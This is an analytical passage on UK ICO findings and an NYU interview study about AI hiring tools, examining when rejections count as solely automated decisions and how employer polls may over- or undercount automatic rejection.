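The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on conversations with employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO approached the employers, who took part voluntarily. According to the report's *Introduction*, ICO staff searched for employers that seemed likely to use automated hiring tools, partly by reading customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites. They checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, then picked a mix of sectors, vendors and hiring stages.

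The ICO held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by email. Some employers demonstrated their software from both the applicant's and the employer's side. The ICO also read privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how employers used personal data. This is much better evidence than a poll, which relies only on what respondents say. But the ICO calls the exercise voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and doesn't report checking a sample of rejected applications to see whether anyone had opened them.

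Most of the employers thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were.

The distinction has legal consequences. At the time of the conversations, UK law generally prohibited employers from letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Since 5 February 2026, employers have been allowed to do so in most cases, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information. They must tell applicants about these decisions and let them respond, get a human review and contest the outcome. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions has no reason to set up these safeguards. The ICO found that employers lacked the required safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision.

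The old law also gave employers a strong reason to call their software "decision support", whether or not it was. Most American employers face no such general prohibition, so they may be less inclined to use that label, and the ICO's findings may not apply to the American polls.

### The test of meaningful human involvement

Under the current law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter of the ICO's report on this test, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. They must also actually consider whether the software got it right. Human involvement is therefore not meaningful if a manager could overrule the software but never checks its decisions, or if an assistant reads every application but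 has no power to change the outcome.

In one ICO case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can see every rating and every applicant's answers, and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated because the manager has "rubber-stamped" them.

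Suppose that 340 of 500 applicants are red and the manager glances at each red one for three seconds. Rejecting them all takes 17 minutes, compared with five hours and forty minutes at a minute each. Because the manager looked at each of them and personally clicked "reject", a pollster who asked whether a person reviews each rejection would probably hear yes.

In a second example, from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, software scores applicants, automatically rejects anyone below a pass mark, and ranks the rest. A manager then interviews the people at the top and rejects the others without considering every application. Suppose that 300 of 500 applicants fall below the pass mark, and the manager interviews 20 of the remaining 200. The ICO would count the manager's 180 rejections as automated, along with the software's 300, so only the 20 people interviewed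 would get a decision from a person.

The ICO also describes a process that passes. Software ranks applicants by their answers to interview questions, and a recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, with access to other material such as CVs, before deciding about each person. This process can use the same software as the failing examples, but the recruiter also reads about the people near the bottom.

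None of these examples includes a minimum reading time, and it would be hard to set one. Recruiters who don't use AI often spend only about half a minute on a resume, and their decisions are still human judgements. The problem arises when the person adopts the software's result without forming a view of the applicant.

The ICO also doesn't count designing the software or choosing the qualities it looks for as human involvement in the decision, because this happens long before anyone applies and can't change the outcome for a particular applicant. The ICO's position undercuts some vendors' argument that people do all the rejecting because a person set every rule.

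### Why knockout questions don't count

The ICO found that employers also used yes/no questions, which it calls "kill questions", to remove applicants without the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. It regards these filters as static rules, not decisions.

A threshold on a match score is also a rule that a person set in advance, but the software has to judge the applicant before it can apply the threshold, whereas a knockout question needs only the applicant's own answer. Some rules are harder to classify, and the ICO's examples don't settle how to treat them. If the software rejects anyone who enters less than five years of experience on a form, it is probably just enforcing a static rule. If an AI model works out the number of years from the resume, that looks more like an evaluation.

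Excluding knockout questions makes sense for the right to work, because a human reviewer would have to reject the applicant anyway. It makes less sense for qualifications that aren't legally necessary. Many of the executives in the 2020 Harvard survey had recently hired people who lacked something in the job posting. If a form had asked about the missing requirement, software could have rejected someone a manager would have hired. Under the ICO's approach, that rejection wouldn't count as an automated decision, so the applicant wouldn't get the safeguards that apply to one.

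### Why rejected applicants get the least attention

The ICO noticed the conflict between efficiency and human involvement most when employers were rejecting applicants. Employers generally told it that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose manually who went through to the next stage. But they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

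So a manager can weigh a successful applicant's score, profile and answers, but reject another applicant in the same process with a click because the score was low. An employer describing this process with its successful applicants in mind will truthfully say that a person considered each of them.

This is hard to avoid, because software that sorts applicants saves time mainly by letting people skip some of them. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs, and assesses the personality of everyone who meets the basic requirements. It doesn't say whether this company passed the test. Spending one minute on each application would take a person about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. An employer could reasonably spend that long filling 100 jobs, but it would cancel much of the benefit of the software.

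The law firm DLA Piper considers the ICO's standard a high bar for employers with many applicants, and expects many of them to accept that their decisions are automated and adopt the safeguards instead. DLA Piper sells advice on this, but the prediction is plausible because giving applicants a right to human review costs much less than reviewing everyone. If it comes true, more British employers will openly say that software rejects applicants, even if their practices stay the same. A poll comparing 2025 with 2027 could then show a large rise in automatic rejection when employers had only changed how they describe their decisions.

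### What 16 employers out of 37 can show

The 16 out of 37 (43%) is not an estimate of how many British employers let software reject people. The ICO looked for employers that seemed to be making automated decisions, so its sample should contain far more of them than a random one would. Within the sample, 16 may be an undercount, because employers were describing their own practices to a regulator that could take action against them, and probably described them favourably. The ICO saw no clear evidence that the other 21 were making automated decisions, but it didn't conclude that they had meaningful review. Some of the employers it contacted had stopped using automated recruitment altogether.

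It's also unclear how many employers were wrong about their own process. The ICO's account shows that some of the 16 had called their tools decision support, but it doesn't give the number. The number can't be worked out from the totals either, because "most" of 37 could be as few as 19, and 19 and 16 add up to only 35. If all 16 had called their tools decision support, then 43% of the sample had misdescribed their own hiring, but the true figure could be much lower.

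DLA Piper's summary is less careful with these numbers. It states that most employers thought they were using decision support but that "in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions". A reader could take this to mean that nearly all employers did this. The ICO's own chapter uses almost the same words, and the count of 16 appears elsewhere in the report.

The ICO named no employers or products and didn't examine what happened to applicants, so outsiders can't check its judgements. It also doesn't say how many of the 16 used an automatic threshold and how many had managers who rubber-stamped rejections, the distinction that matters most for interpreting the polls. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations, which suggests they didn't strongly object to its conclusions, though agreeing with a regulator is also usually easier than disputing its findings.

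The ICO supports its findings with a poll by Zinc, a background-checking company. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*, 37% of the 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals polled "automate rejections entirely". That phrase could mean that software chooses whom to reject, or only that it sends the emails. The figure could also include knockout questions, which the ICO doesn't count. The poll therefore adds little to what the ICO learned from employers directly.

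The ICO (2026) also consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May. The consultation was about how to explain the law, and it doesn't appear to have produced new evidence on what employers do.

### Recruiters who felt in control

In the New York University study, Surati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking recruiters about their own work. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 people who had used generative AI in hiring. They found most of the interviewees through current job adverts on LinkedIn, because they worried that searching by name or title would favour people whom LinkedIn's algorithms promote.

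The interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire instead of speaking generally. This is a good way to learn about human review because someone who says a person always makes the decision may describe something different when going through an actual vacancy step by step.

Participants overwhelmingly felt that they controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A director of recruitment said his organisation didn't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring".

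But a senior recruiter whose AI agent screened applicants by itself said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. Another recruiter, who used her company's AI tool for the first round of screening, compared it to a filter that stopped applicants from wasting her time. She trusted it enough not to feel she had to double-check whom it removed.

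The second recruiter's practice is more worrying for applicants because it concerned the people the filter removed. Applicants the first recruiter moved forward still had an interview, where someone could notice the agent's mistakes.

The first recruiter's explanation shows how a person can sincerely claim control without reviewing anything. She set the instructions and would take the blame if something went wrong. These are real forms of control over the system, but they don't involve considering any particular applicant. The ICO probably wouldn't accept them as meaningful involvement, since it says that configuring a scoring model doesn't count.

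Some of the study's other evidence is less convincing. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it writes job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, and summarises interviews. This influence can affect results. The same director of recruitment said that his team had once used AI-written criteria without checking them, and applicants were ranked wrongly because one criterion shouldn't have been there. But a recruiter who lets AI draft interview questions, then interviews the applicants and chooses one, has made the decision in the ordinary sense. Likewise, one participant exaggerated only slightly, if at all, when he said that his interview tool provided "transcript only", although he also used it to find everything an applicant had said about pay.

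The study doesn't report how many of the 22 interviewees let AI remove applicants without checking, and the clear examples come from only a couple of people. Others set firm limits on its use. The recruiter who called herself the deciding factor used several AI tools but didn't trust AI "at all" for screening, so her claim may well have been accurate. The interviews show that people sometimes have less control than they claim, but not how common this is.

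### How both errors affect the polls

These two studies give a reason to think polls undercount automatic rejection. The manager who glances at red applicants and the recruiter who trusts her filter could both honestly tell a pollster that humans make the decisions. Polls can also overcount AI rejections, because managers may count knockout questions as AI. The table applies the ICO's test to the five ways a recruiter with 500 applicants could end up reading only 40.

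| Arrangement | Solely automated under the ICO's test | What the employer might tell a pollster | Effect on the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout rules | No | AI rejects applicants | Overcount |
| Match-score threshold | Yes | AI rejects applicants | None |
| Bulk approval of AI's rejections | Yes, unless the recruiter considers each applicant | A person makes every rejection | Undercount |
| AI ranking, with the bottom unread | Yes | A person makes every rejection | Undercount |
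| Reading in order of arrival, without AI | Probably not | We don't use AI | None |

The ICO's test doesn't match any of the three readings of "AI rejects without human review" given at the start. It leaves out the knockout rules that the middle reading includes, and adds two arrangements in which a person does the rejecting. Someone who thinks any rejection by software should count would disagree with the first row and wouldn't think knockout rules cause an overcount.

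The two errors can also hide each other. Suppose that 100 employers use AI in hiring, and 40 of them tell a pollster that it rejects applicants without human review. Of these, 25 have only knockout rules. The other 60 employers say that a person reviews every rejection, but at 25 of them the person is rubber-stamping. By the ICO's test, the correct number is:

(40 − 25) + 25 = 40

The poll's figure of 40% is exactly right, although half of the employers gave the wrong answer.

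### Which error is larger

No study has measured both errors in the same group of employers, so nobody knows which is larger overall, but the polls' results limit how large each could be. In Resume Builder's 2024 poll, 71% of AI users said that AI rejects applicants and 29% said that humans oversee every rejection. The poll could therefore understate rejection without human review by at most 29 points because of rubber-stamping, and could in theory overstate it by as many as 71 points because of knockout rules or other misunderstandings. In the earlier Resume Genius poll, about 25% of managers reported some automatic rejection and 32% said that AI recommends or ranks applicants but humans make the final decisions, so the possible error from rubber-stamping is slightly larger than that from knockout rules.

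These are limits rather than estimates, but they suggest the highest poll figures are more likely to be too high than too low, at least by the ICO's test. Enhancv's interviews with recruiters also fit this, since 84% relied on knockout questions and only 8% had software that rejected people on other grounds. But Enhancv's 8% excluded rubber-stamping and applicants nobody reached, so that comparison can't show how large the undercount is.

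Undercounting is a bigger danger in surveys that ask employers directly whether they make automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's likely costs and effects, cites a 2024 government survey. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making for any purpose, and 10% of large ones did. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems decision support instead, and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved in many systems.

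That inference is hard to reconcile with the ICO's recruitment report from the same month, which found that employers often apply the "decision support" label wrongly. It would be better to conclude that few businesses *say* they make automated decisions. The same draft cites other government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The manager in the red, amber and green example could easily have given the same answer as the 84%.

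Employers could check their own records for rubber-stamping by counting how often managers advance applicants the software rated red. If managers confirmed all 2,000 red ratings in a year, either the software was remarkably good or nobody was really checking. A blind re-reading of some rejected applications, as described earlier, could show which. Records of whether anyone opened each application would also help, although a manager can open one without considering it.

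Regulators may collect some of this evidence. In November 2026, the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced a topic for coordinated enforcement in 2027. *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, identifies the topic as recruitment using AI. If the authorities examine records of individual rejections as well as employers' descriptions of their process, they could measure how often human reviewers actually considered the applicants who were rejected.
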